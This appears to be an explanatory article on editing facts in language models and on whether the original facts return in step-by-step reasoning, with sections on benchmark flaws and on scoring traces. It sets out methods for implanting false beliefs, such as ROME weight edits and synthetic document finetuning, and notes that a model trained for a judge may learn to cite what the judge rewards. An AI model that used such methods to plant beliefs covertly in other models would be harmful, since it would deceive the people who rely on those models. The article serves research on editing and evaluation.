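# Chain-of-thought reasoning and the return of original facts after knowledge editing

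## What it means to edit a fact in a model that reasons step by step

Knowledge editing means changing one fact, or a limited set of facts, in what a large language model states, while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Some of the facts a model learns in training are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining the model would fix them, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts one training run of the LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million. Editing is a cheap alternative. Researchers also use it to implant statements they know to be false, since control over what a model treats as true could be useful in safety work.

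Researchers usually test an edit by asking the model for the changed fact and checking its answer. But many current models write out intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before they answer. An edit that works on the direct question can fail during those steps, and the original fact can reappear in the trace or the answer. We call this reversion.

### Facts as triples, and the Eiffel Tower

The literature writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o): a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object:

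(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

The triple on the left is the original fact, and the triple on the right is the edited fact, which need not be true. CounterFact, a standard test set, deliberately uses false statements because they are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. If the model produces one after the edit, the edit is the likely cause.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge*. They edit a model's knowledge so that the Eiffel Tower is in London instead of Paris, then ask which country it is in. The correct answer is now England. To reach it, the model must combine the edited fact with a second fact that it already has and that the edit doesn't change, (London, country, England). Sun and colleagues found that edited models still tend to answer France.

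Two invented traces illustrate what a model might write when it reasons step by step. The first is "The Eiffel Tower is in London, London is in England, so the answer is England." The second is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, so the answer is France." Both could come from a model that replies "London" when someone asks it directly for the city. The second trace's only fault is its starting point. Each step follows from the one before, so a check for coherent reasoning would let it pass.

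### Ways to edit a fact

Locate-then-edit methods look for the place in the network where a fact comes from and change the weights there. The best known is ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a model on a factual prompt three times: once normally, once with noise added to the subject so that the model lost the answer, and once with the noise but with a single internal state set back to its clean value. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state matters for recall. In GPT-2 XL the decisive states at the subject's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) depended on the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a network as a lookup table, in which a key vector k* for the subject retrieves a value vector v* for its property. It first finds a v* that makes the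 model produce o*, and then replaces W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and what W returned before. The added term is a rank-one matrix (one column times one row), and it makes k* retrieve v* while disturbing the other entries as little as possible.

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts together. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the model still gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the direct prompts. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), adds a safeguard for the model's other facts. If K₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve, a projection matrix P turns the planned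 change Δ into ΔP, with ΔPK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the preserved keys retrieve exactly what they did before. In practice, a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia triples stands in for K₀. None of these three methods has a term in its objective for facts that follow from the original one. If the model has other facts that place the tower in Paris, nothing in the objective requires the edit to change them.

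Fine-tuning, a simpler method, continues ordinary training on the edited fact until the model assigns o* a high probability, sometimes with a cap on how far any weight may move. The low-rank version, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices whose product is added to them.

Synthetic document finetuning uses much more text than ROME. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the edited fact holds. They then have a language model propose kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), draft ideas for each kind, write the documents and revise them. Finally, they use LoRA to train the model being edited on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without measures such as this mixing, the model brings up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated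 questions. Unlike the single statement used in a ROME edit, the documents can spell out consequences of the fact, for instance that visitors to the tower now need British money.

Stored-memory methods keep the edit apart from the original weights. GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues) saves the internal activation that the edited question produces, along with a learned replacement. When a later input produces an activation within a set distance of the saved one, GRACE substitutes the replacement at that layer; otherwise the model runs as before. For models that generate text, it makes the substitution at the last token of the prompt, before any of the trace exists. WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix and edits only the copy. For each input, it measures how much the two matrices' outputs differ and uses the edited copy when the difference exceeds a threshold.

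In-context editing puts the edited fact in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. IKE, introduced in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023), places the new fact and up to 32 demonstrations before the question. Some demonstrations copy a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show an unrelated answer staying the same. Selective contextual reasoning (SCR), introduced in *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025), uses no demonstrations. It stores the edited facts as plain text, retrieves the most relevant ones for each question and has the model judge whether they bear on it. If they do, SCR adds them to the prompt. Otherwise, the model sees only the question.

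In-context editing and weight editing differ in whether the edited fact is in the model's context as it reasons. After an in-context edit, the words "the Eiffel Tower is in London" remain in the context for the whole trace. Weight editing changes the model's parameters instead, so the model has to recall the fact each time it needs it, at least until it has written the fact in the trace.

### The four standard scores

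Researchers usually grade an edit on four scores: reliability, generalization, portability and locality. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) define the first three as the share of test questions on which the model's most probable answer is the one the edit calls for, and locality as the share on which its answer has not changed. For the Eiffel Tower, the questions might be:

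| Score | Question to the edited model | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | London |
| Generalization | In what city would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower? | London |
| Locality | Which city is the Colosseum in? | The same as before the edit |
| Portability | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | England |

Only portability involves reasoning. Yao and colleagues introduced it because the reworded questions then in use changed little except the phrasing. In their example, the edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the test asks which city he lived in as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. They kept only questions whose second fact (here, where the University of Michigan is) the model could already supply, so a wrong answer does not simply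 mean that the model lacked that fact.

On GPT-J, ROME scored 99 percent on direct questions but 51 percent on these one-hop questions. IKE fell from almost 100 to 55 percent, even though the edited fact was in the prompt. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change, fell from 98 to 11 percent. GPT-J is now an old and small model, so we can learn little about current models from the exact figures. But they do show that an edited model with a near-perfect reliability score can still fail at the next inference.

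Portability should be interpreted carefully as a measure of reasoning because Yao and colleagues include not only one-hop questions but also questions that use another name for the subject and questions that reverse the relation. IKE scored 93 percent on the reversed questions, so an average over all three types would obscure its weaker performance on the one-hop questions. Sun and colleagues used only the one-hop questions and also examined the edited models' wrong answers. Depending on the editing method, 12 to 49 percent of the tokens GPT-J produced appeared in the unedited model's answer but not in the correct one, so a good part of the failure was reversion to the original answer rather than random error.

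Portability also checks only the final answer, so it would count a model as successful even if it reached "England" without going through London. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a score called grounded success, which requires both a correct answer and a trace that relies on the edited fact.

### Reasoning on request and reasoning by training

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, either with an instruction such as "think step by step" or with a few worked examples. It does not change the model's weights. The technique depends on the model generating text one token at a time, with everything written so far as input to the next. Once the model has written "London" or "Paris", it can use that word in the following step without having to recall it again.

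A reasoning-trained model writes out its steps without being asked. Its developers train it to do so, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and training strengthens those that earn a reward, for example for a correct final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Smaller models often learn to do this by distillation, which means training on the traces of a larger reasoning model. Reasoning models typically write the trace in a marked-off block before giving the answer.

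When a model reasons in steps only because it is prompted to, a tester can ask the same question with and without steps and attribute any difference to the steps. A reasoning-trained model normally produces a trace before every answer, even to a direct question, although some models let the user switch it off. The trace also tends to be longer and often revisits its own earlier claims, so the model may have to recall the edited fact correctly more than once.

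### Two opposite expectations

Written steps should help because they let the model recall the two facts separately. When asked for the country directly, the model has to combine the edited fact with a second one internally before it writes the first word of its answer. With written steps, the first recall is the direct question, which the edit was designed to make the model answer correctly, and the second concerns London, which nobody edited. If each recall succeeded 99 percent of the time, independently of the other, the chain would be right about 98 percent of the time, compared with the 51 percent that ROME reached on GPT-J. The method in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) is designed to work this way. The model first generates a reasoning chain from the edited fact and the question, and then answers from the chain.

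Longer reasoning could instead make the original fact more likely to return, because every sentence about the tower is another place where "Paris" can appear, and later steps build on it once it does. If each step had a 2 percent chance of reversion and the model never corrected itself, a two-step trace would keep the edit 96 percent of the time, but a thirty-step trace only about 55 percent. The original fact can also return through related facts. In an example from *ThinkEval* (2025), the edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model is never asked which school Harry attended, but its answers about who his schoolmates were (Ron Weasley), which house Ron is in (Gryffindor) and which school Gryffindor belongs to (Hogwarts) lead back to the original fact.

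Some direct observations favour the second view. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined individual outputs of edited reasoning models and found that an edit could produce the correct next token while the reasoning still relied on outdated knowledge. Huang and colleagues edited models that read images as well as text, and they describe traces that mention the edited fact and then reject it because the picture shows something else. This is weaker evidence about text-only models, which have no picture to contradict the edit.

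Both calculations above rest on assumptions that only experiments can check. The hopeful one assumes that the model recalls the edited fact as reliably in the middle of a trace as it does when asked directly, and the pessimistic one assumes that the model never corrects a slip once it has written it. A model that sometimes writes the original answer, "Paris", but usually corrects it would do well on long traces, while one that first writes the edited answer, "London", and then reverts to "Paris" would do worse as its traces get longer.

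## How to score the reasoning trace as well as the answer

The final answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that answers "France" may never have retrieved London, or may have retrieved it and then overrode it. These failures need different repairs, so the score has to cover both the trace and the answer.

### Seven outcomes

The table gives an invented reasoning trace for each outcome worth distinguishing when the edited model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

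| Outcome | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact used throughout | The Eiffel Tower is in London. London is in England. | England |
| Original fact used silently | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Paris is in France. | France |
| Edited fact stated, then rejected | The Eiffel Tower is in London. Wait, no, it is in Paris, which is in France. | France |
| Original fact in the trace, edited answer | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, beside the Seine. | England |
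| Edited fact in the trace, original answer | The Eiffel Tower is in London. London is in England. | France |
| Invented reconciliation | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. This must be the Paris in England. | England |
| Breakdown | The Eiffel Tower is the tower of the tower of the tower | Anything, or none |

Ren and colleagues print several messy traces from an edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning-trained model. One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. When they asked for the father, the trace began with "Dagobert?", rejected that answer, went through several checks and ended with Clovis I, a Frankish king. This did not restore the original fact, which is that Eteocles' father is Oedipus. The edit seems to have linked Eteocles to Frankish history without making the model give Dagobert as its final answer. A tester should therefore record each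 final answer as edited, original or something else, rather than count every failed edit as a reversion.

Another edit moved the star Tau Herculis from the constellation Hercules to "Hornax". The model reconciled the two by treating Hornax as the star's name, and it answered Hercules. A third edit gave Kanye West a child called William Walker Scranton. The model described William Walker as a film character and ended by explaining West's real name, which was not the question.

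All three were direct questions, worded exactly as in the edit. Each trace opens with all or part of the edited answer, which the model then abandons. A search of the trace for "Dagobert" or "Hornax" would find the word but would not show that the model rejected it.

### Why teacher forcing cannot detect them

Many published editing scores come from teacher forcing, in which the model never writes freely. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure, which works like this:

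1. The tester joins the question q to the correct answer, whose tokens are y₁ to yₙ, and gives the model the whole string.
2. In a single pass, the model predicts a token for every position in the answer. Its prediction at position i depends on the question and on the correct tokens before i, whatever it would have written there itself.
3. The tester compares each prediction with the correct token and usually reports the share that match:

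(1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxₜ P(t | q, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ]

In free generation, the model predicts each token from its own earlier tokens instead of the correct ones. A reasoning-trained model also writes a trace r before it answers, so each answer token aᵢ comes from P(t | q, r, a₁…aᵢ₋₁).

Teacher forcing produces no trace r. The tester puts the correct answer where the trace would have begun, so none of the seven outcomes can occur. A model that would have written "London? Wait, no" is still scored as fully correct for "London". Teacher forcing also hides errors in longer answers. If the correct answer is "London, England" and the model would have started with "Paris", the tester still supplies "London", which makes "England" easy to predict.

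The effect is large even for models that don't reason before answering. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an average success rate of 38.5 percent under ordinary question-answering conditions, where earlier work had reported about 96 percent. The two evaluations also differ in prompt, stopping rule and grader, so teacher forcing accounts for only part of the drop. To isolate its share, they tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions. When the prompt contained a task instruction, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's success rate from 93 to 85 percent and WISE's from 84 to 59 percent.

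The stopping rule mattered more for ROME. It scored 78 percent when Yang and colleagues cut the output at the length of the correct answer, and 56 percent when they let the model stop on its own. The extra text repeated the answer, went off topic or contradicted the answer, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting a reasoning model's output at that length would remove nearly all of it.

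Teacher forcing can also credit a model with an edit before the edit is made. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the facts they were about to write into it. The model scored 46 percent under teacher forcing and 18 percent in free generation. After editing with AlphaEdit, the scores were 96 and 78 percent.

*KLOD* (August 2026), an editing paper, still calls teacher forcing the standard protocol and uses it for its main results. It also checks 500 cases with free generation. In that check, most of the edited models gave the exact edited answer to more than 99 percent of direct questions, so free generation doesn't always lower a score. But those questions asked for a short answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning trace where it could change its answer. On reworded questions, scores in the same check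 were between 48 and 62 percent.

### Grounded success and its companion measures

To compute grounded success, Huang and colleagues have a language model judge the answer and the trace of each output. If Aᵢ is 1 when the answer in output i matches the edited fact, and Tᵢ is 1 when the trace explicitly bases the answer on that fact, then over N outputs

grounded success = (1/N) Σᵢ AᵢTᵢ

A score that counts an output only when both the answer and the reasoning trace are correct can never exceed the plain answer score. The difference between the two scores is the share of outputs that reach the right answer with wrong or missing reasoning.

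For multi-hop questions, Huang and colleagues add two measures of the chain itself. "Intermediate entity used" is the percentage of chains in which the edited entity served as a step, as London does on the way to England. Their models answer questions about images, so "Used visual instead" is the percentage in which the model fell back on what the picture shows. In a text-only test, the tester can record whether the model went through Paris instead. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. When they fine-tuned edits into Qwen2.5-VL and used pictures that contradicted the edits, the edited entity served as a step in 62.5 percent of chains and the model fell back on the picture in 26 percent.

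Both chain measures can differ from the final-answer score. Huang and colleagues' own system used the edited entity in 97 percent of multi-hop chains with contradicting pictures but got the final answer right in only 41 percent. The chain score shows that most of the errors came after the edited step, whereas someone with only the answer score would conclude that the edit had mostly failed to reach the reasoning.

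They also report a format rate, the share of outputs with a well-formed trace and answer, which a simple rule can check. Edit independence, their locality measure, requires that an irrelevant edit affect neither the trace nor the answer. Asked where the Colosseum is, a model that mentions in its trace the edited fact that the Eiffel Tower is in London could still answer "Rome" and pass an ordinary locality test, but it would fail this one.

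Huang and colleagues compared teacher-forced accuracy with grounded success on 200 single edits, using six editing methods and two models. On Vision-R1, which is reasoning-trained, teacher-forced accuracy was higher by 5.5 points in the best case (IKE, with a picture compatible with the edit) and by 99 points in the worst (WISE, with a picture that contradicted it). On LLaVA-1.5, which is not reasoning-trained, the gap stayed under 23 points. They attribute the difference to the reasoning trace, where a model can reject the edit or lose its format altogether.

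The comparison shows that a model can get a near-perfect teacher-forced score and a grounded success of almost zero. It is weaker evidence that reasoning training is the cause. Qwen2.5-VL, which has no reasoning training, did worse with IKE than Vision-R1 did, at 24 percent against 57 on compatible pictures. LLaVA-1.5 writes no trace, so the condition on the trace can hardly mean the same thing for it, yet its grounded success reached 99.7 percent with IKE in the main results. After LoRA edits, Vision-R1 scored 73 percent on new photographs of the same subjects, although none of its outputs had the required format. Presumably the judge accepted reasoning outside the marked block or did not require any. Anyone who adopts the measure should decide beforehand how to grade an output with no trace.

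### Ten traces scored two ways

Suppose a tester collects ten traces for the question about the tower's country. Four use the edited fact throughout, and each of the other six outcomes occurs once. The trace that breaks down happens to end in "England".

| Outcome | Traces | Answer is England | Grounded success | London used as a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact used throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
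| Original fact used silently | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited fact stated, then rejected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original fact in the trace, edited answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited fact in the trace, original answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Invented reconciliation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Breakdown | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Answer matching gives a score of 7 out of 10, and grounded success gives 4. The three outputs that make up the difference matter because the model may get the next question wrong. A model that reached "England" by way of Paris may well say that visitors to the tower pay in euros. One of the three wrong answers came from a trace that handled the edit correctly and went wrong only at the end. Paris was a step in four traces, two of which still ended in "England", so counting "France" answers would understate how often the original fact came back.

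### Running the test

The edited model should generate all the text after the question until it stops on its own. The test also needs a control for prompt wording, because an instruction can weaken an edit before any reasoning starts. When Yang and colleagues added a line before the question asking the model to answer it, GRACE's score fell from 99.8 to 41 percent, even under teacher forcing. The other methods lost between 5 and 7 points. "Think step by step" is also an added instruction, so before attributing a failure to the reasoning steps, a tester should try an instruction of similar length that doesn't ask for them.

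One trace per question is rarely enough. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so produces only one trace. With random sampling, the same model may revert in some traces and not in others. If it reverts 10 percent of the time, one sample will usually contain no reversion, while ten independent samples have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one. The tester should average the samples for each question before averaging across edits, since ten traces about the Eiffel Tower test only one edit. The number of edits also limits precision. A score of 40 percent on 200 edits has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. On ten edits, the plausible range would be about 12 to 74 percent.

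The token limit must leave room for the trace to finish. Ren and colleagues allowed their reasoning-trained model 1,024 tokens and the others 50. A trace that hits the limit has no final answer, and marking it wrong confuses slow reasoning with reversion, so it's better to count unfinished traces separately. One way to choose the limit is to run the unedited model on the same questions and find the length at which nearly all its traces finish. If the edited model still runs over, the end of the trace will show whether it was reasoning or repeating itself. Repetition is a breakdown that a longer limit won't fix.

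Few testers can read thousands of traces, so most use a second language model as a judge. Yang and colleagues' prompt contains the question, the correct answer, the model's answer, and examples of good and bad answers, and the judge replies with a single letter. Answers that contradict the target or repeat themselves count as wrong. Gu and colleagues used a template from that work and found that the judge's scores could be higher or lower than those from exact matching. AlphaEdit's score rose from 78 to 84 percent, while the score for RLEdit, an editor based on reinforcement learning, fell from 73 to 59. Scores from different graders are therefore hard to compare.

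To score a trace, the judge needs the original fact, the edited fact, the whole trace and the answer. It should assign one of the seven outcomes and quote the sentence it based that choice on, so that a person can check the verdict quickly.

Checking the judge against people is essential, but the published checks don't settle whether judges can grade traces. Ren and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with people on 250 random cases and found 96 percent agreement; the true figure probably lies between 93 and 98 percent. But their judge only had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, which is easier than deciding whether a trace uses a fact or merely mentions it. Huang and colleagues had a judge read whole traces, but they report human agreement, of over 95 percent, only for the construction of their test set.

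Overall agreement can also make a poor judge look good. If 97 percent of the outputs are failures, a judge that marks every output as a failure will agree with people 97 percent of the time. Testers should report agreement separately for each outcome and have people read extra examples of the rare outcomes.

### What a trace can show about the computation behind the answer

Scorers judge grounded success from the text the model writes. If the model relies on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in its trace, the original fact has come back, whatever the answer. A trace that contains "London" is weaker evidence of success, because the model may have reached its answer without using that sentence.

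A model can easily produce a trace for an answer fixed in advance. *EtCon* (2025), an editing method, does this to make training data. Its prompt gives the model the edited answer and asks for a step-by-step analysis, without mentioning any update. The method then replaces the model's final answer with the exact edited fact. The result reads like ordinary reasoning.

Training can also teach a model to write what the judge looks for. Huang and colleagues reward their system for citing the edited fact in its trace. When the picture conflicts with that fact, full reward requires both the citation and a contrast word such as "however". High grounded success from this system may therefore partly reflect a habit of citing. Removing this reward left grounded success almost unchanged, but the example traces used earlier in training had already taught the model to cite.

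There is good evidence that text in the context can change the answer. Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the original answer and the edited one, sometimes after a passage supporting the original. The unedited model had written those passages, so they resemble what it might write in a trace. For models edited with AlphaEdit, adding the passage cut the share of edited answers from 79 to 6 percent. The tester supplied the text, and a model may respond differently to sentences it generates itself. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a stray "Paris" in a trace is harmless.

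The same experiments show that a written answer can be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in another format. After RLEdit edits, the model wrote the edited answer to 73 percent of questions but picked it from a list only 42 percent of the time. For UltraEdit, another recent method, the figures were 59 and 37 percent. AlphaEdit showed no such gap, at 78 and 79 percent. Gu and colleagues call the mismatch surface compliance and conclude that the edit has not replaced the underlying memory. That may go too far, since the list shows the model the original answer, which could itself prompt the reversion. Asking for the same fact in a second format is still an easy check.

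*STEAM* (2025) looks inside the model, using the logit lens to convert the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next word. For facts the model already knew, the probability of the right object rose gradually from layer to layer. For edited facts, it rose sharply from the middle layers onward, which *STEAM* interprets as a shortcut around the model's usual process. Two models could therefore write the same sentence about London after quite different computations. This result alone does not show whether the shortcut makes later steps fail.

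*ACE* (2025) tests whether an edit passes through the intermediate step of a multi-hop question. In its example, the chain runs from basketball to the USA. Masking the part of the edit that supplies the final answer left the model's internal activation for "basketball" intact but reduced the activation for the answer by more than 40 percent. *ACE* presents this as definitive evidence that the edit travels along the chain. The result does show that the model represents the intermediate step independently of that part of the edit, but showing that the answer depends on the step would require disturbing the activation for "basketball" and checking whether "USA" changes.

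A tester can do something similar with a written trace, without access to the model's internals. The tester stops the model after "The Eiffel Tower is in London", changes "London" to "Rome", and lets it continue. If the answer becomes Italy, it depends on the written step. If the model still answers England, the answer came from somewhere else, even though a judge would have rated the original trace as grounded.

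## Testing the edit with questions that need several facts

If an edit changes which city the Eiffel Tower is in, a model needs two facts to say which country the tower is in, the edited city and the country that city belongs to. Multi-hop benchmarks contain thousands of questions like this, some needing as many as four facts. They list the correct answers before and after the edit, so a tester can tell whether a wrong answer is the original one or some other mistake. Most published scores, however, count only the answers that are correct after the edit.

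### How MQuAKE builds a question

The benchmark behind most of this work comes from *MQuAKE* (2023). Each item is a chain of facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next:

(s₁, r₁, o₁), (o₁, r₂, o₂), …

The question names the first subject and the relations, and the model has to find the objects itself. An edit replaces one or more facts, and following the chain again gives the new correct answer. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, print this item:

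| Part of the item | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | Lou Pearlman is a citizen of the United States | Lou Pearlman is a citizen of India |
| Second fact | The capital of the United States is Washington | The capital of India is Taloga |
| Question | What is the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman belonged? | The same |
| Final answer | Washington | Taloga |

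This example has two edits, the second of which changes India's capital from New Delhi to Taloga. A model that answers "Washington" has not applied the first edit, while one that answers "New Delhi" has applied the first but reverted to the original fact for the second. The benchmark lists only "Washington" as the original answer, so a count of original answers misses reversions later in the chain.

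According to *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and are limited to 37 relations and the most common fifth of entities. GPT-3.5-turbo turned each chain of facts into a question, worded in three ways. The benchmark has 9,218 items with invented edits and 1,868 based on real changes over time. Most studies use a subset of 3,000 items with invented edits, divided equally among chains of two, three and four facts. By Zhong and colleagues' counts, the edits replace every fact in the chain in 1,065 of these items, as they do in Pearlman's. Such items test whether a model can combine edited facts, but not whether it can combine an edited fact with one it learned before the edit.

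The usual scoring rule is generous because it counts an item as correct if the model gets any of the three wordings right. A model with an independent 30 percent chance of answering each wording correctly would pass 66 percent of the items. A model could also pass an item while giving the original answer to two of its wordings. Zhang and colleagues average over the wordings instead, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores under the usual rule.

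### Accuracy with and without written steps

GPT-J correctly answered 43.4 percent of the multi-hop questions in *MQuAKE* before any edit and 7.6 percent after ROME edits. The edited model often did well on rewordings of the edited fact itself, so it mainly had trouble combining that fact with others.

In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J with ROME and measured its accuracy on each fact in a two-fact question separately. For the two-fact questions, they used a prompt that encouraged the model to answer without intermediate steps. When the edit changed the first fact, the model got that fact right 92.5 percent of the time and the second 90.8 percent. If it had combined them without loss, it would have answered about 84 percent of the two-fact questions correctly, but it answered only 28.3 percent correctly.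 When the edit changed the second fact, the same calculation gives about 60 percent, but the model answered only 3.9 percent correctly. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* proposes that this happens because multi-hop questions draw on deeper layers than the ones editing methods usually change.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether having the model write out its reasoning steps recovers this loss. They used the 3,000-item subset and counted edited and original answers separately. The table shows the percentages for GPT-J. The "no steps" columns are for prompts with example questions and answers, and the "steps" columns are for chain-of-thought prompts.

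| Editing method | Edited answer, no steps | Original answer, no steps | Edited answer, steps | Original answer, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 22.0 | 8.9 | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 53.4 |
| MEMIT | 5.5 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 8.7 | 13.6 | 27.5 | 28.7 |

After ROME edits, written steps tripled the share of correct answers and doubled the share of original answers. The share of answers that were neither fell from 78 to 44 percent. So the steps mostly helped GPT-J finish a chain, sometimes from the edited fact and sometimes from the original one. Among answers that were either correct or original, the correct share rose from 39 to 49 percent with ROME and from 22 to 30 percent with MEMIT. The results therefore give some support both to the expectation that reasoning helps the edit reach the answer and to the expectation that it brings back the original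 fact.

Reasoning steps narrowed the gap to the unedited model in relative terms but widened it in percentage points. The fair comparison is with the unedited model's score on the original answers, which rose from 22 percent without reasoning steps to 55.5 percent with them. The ROME-edited model scored 40 percent as much as the unedited model without steps and 49 percent as much with them, but the gap grew from 13 to 28 percentage points because the unedited model gained more.

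The first row also shows why a tester should run the unedited model as a control. When it reasoned in steps, the unedited model gave the "edited" answer 8.9 percent of the time. Some of these are presumably lucky guesses, since a common answer, such as a large country, will sometimes be right by accident. Fine-tuning scored 11.5 percent, only 2.6 percentage points higher.

These results may not carry over to other models. On GPT-2 XL, which is a quarter of GPT-J's size, writing out reasoning steps made almost no difference after ROME edits. Correct answers rose from 11.7 to 11.8 percent, and original answers fell from 24.9 to 23.6 percent. The model was probably too weak to benefit from reasoning in steps. Zhang and colleagues also graded only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them.

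They found a warning sign that a tester can look for before asking any multi-hop question. After each ROME edit, they asked the direct question and measured how strongly the model still favoured the original object, using the model's raw score for that word, standardised against its scores for all other words. When this residue was higher, the edited model gave more original answers to multi-hop questions and fewer correct ones. He and colleagues saw a similar residue, with the original answer still among the ten most probable tokens in 46 percent of cases after the edit. An edited model can therefore give the new answer to the direct question while still ranking the original one highly. The link between residue and reversion is a correlation, though, and it might arise because well-known facts are both harder to suppress and easier to reason from.

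### Errors in the benchmark

Some of MQuAKE's answer labels are wrong. If a tester applies all the edits in the 3,000-item subset at once, edits from one item can change the correct answer to another item's question. *DeepEdit* (2024) found 998 items with this problem, and Zhong and colleagues later found the same number.

One of their examples involves two items that both depend on the official language of Helsinki. The first item changes that language from Finnish to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien created. The second keeps the language as Finnish but changes its creator to William Shakespeare. With both edits in place, a model that reasons correctly on the second item should answer "Tolkien", but the benchmark lists "Shakespeare" as the correct answer and marks "Tolkien" wrong.

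These errors can lower scores greatly. Zhong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method that stores the edits outside the model and looks them up at each step. With all 3,000 items edited, it scored 39.6 percent on the original benchmark and 71.5 percent on the corrected one. The errors lower the scores of good methods most, because weaker methods apply fewer edits and so run into fewer conflicting ones. On Vicuna-7B with 1,000 items edited, the corrections raised the same method's score by 21 points and a weaker method's by less than one.

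Testing one item at a time avoids these conflicts but does not fix a second error. In 672 of the 3,000 items, all three wordings of the question omit part of the chain. One item is meant to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but the question is only "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" If an edit changes his employer, the answer to the question as worded stays the same, so a model that gives the original answer is correct but may be scored as having reverted. Some of the original answers in Zhang and colleagues' table could be of this kind.

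But this error can't explain the low scores of weight editing. Even if no model could answer any of the 672 faulty items, a perfect edit would still score about 78 percent, far above the 27.5 percent that ROME reached with written steps. It's also unclear how much the faulty wordings matter in practice. In the Llama-3.1 test, rewriting them added 5.5 points when it was the only correction, but once the conflicts between items were gone, the remaining corrections together added only 0.2 points.

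The MQuAKE team has released a second version of the subset, without the conflicts between edited items. Zhong and colleagues count 633 items in this version that still have incomplete questions. Their corrected release includes a set of 6,334 items whose edits do not conflict. This set suits weight editing because all the edits can stay in the model together.

### Wrong answers that are not reversions

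Sun and colleagues, whose Eiffel Tower example opened this subject, call the return of original answers the outdated issue, and they measure it token by token. Let the edited model's answer have m tokens ŷ₁ to ŷₘ, let V_out be the set of tokens in the unedited model's answer, and let V_gold be the set in the correct answer. Then

outdated error = (1/m) Σₜ 1[ŷₜ ∈ V_out and ŷₜ ∉ V_gold]

The second condition excludes tokens that the original and correct answers share. A companion measure replaces V_out with the tokens of the edited object, such as "London". Suppose the unedited model answers "France", the correct answer is "England", and the edited model writes "London France". If each word counts as one token, half of the answer is outdated error and half is the edited object in the wrong place.

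The GPT-J results use one-hop questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. All figures are percentages, and the first column measures how much the model's answer to the direct question overlaps with the edited fact.

| Editing method | Overlap on the direct question | Outdated error | Edited object in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15.3 | 48.8 | 1.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 30.4 | 9.8 |
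| ROME | 99.6 | 15.6 | 21.8 |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 99.9 | 12.4 | 25.8 |

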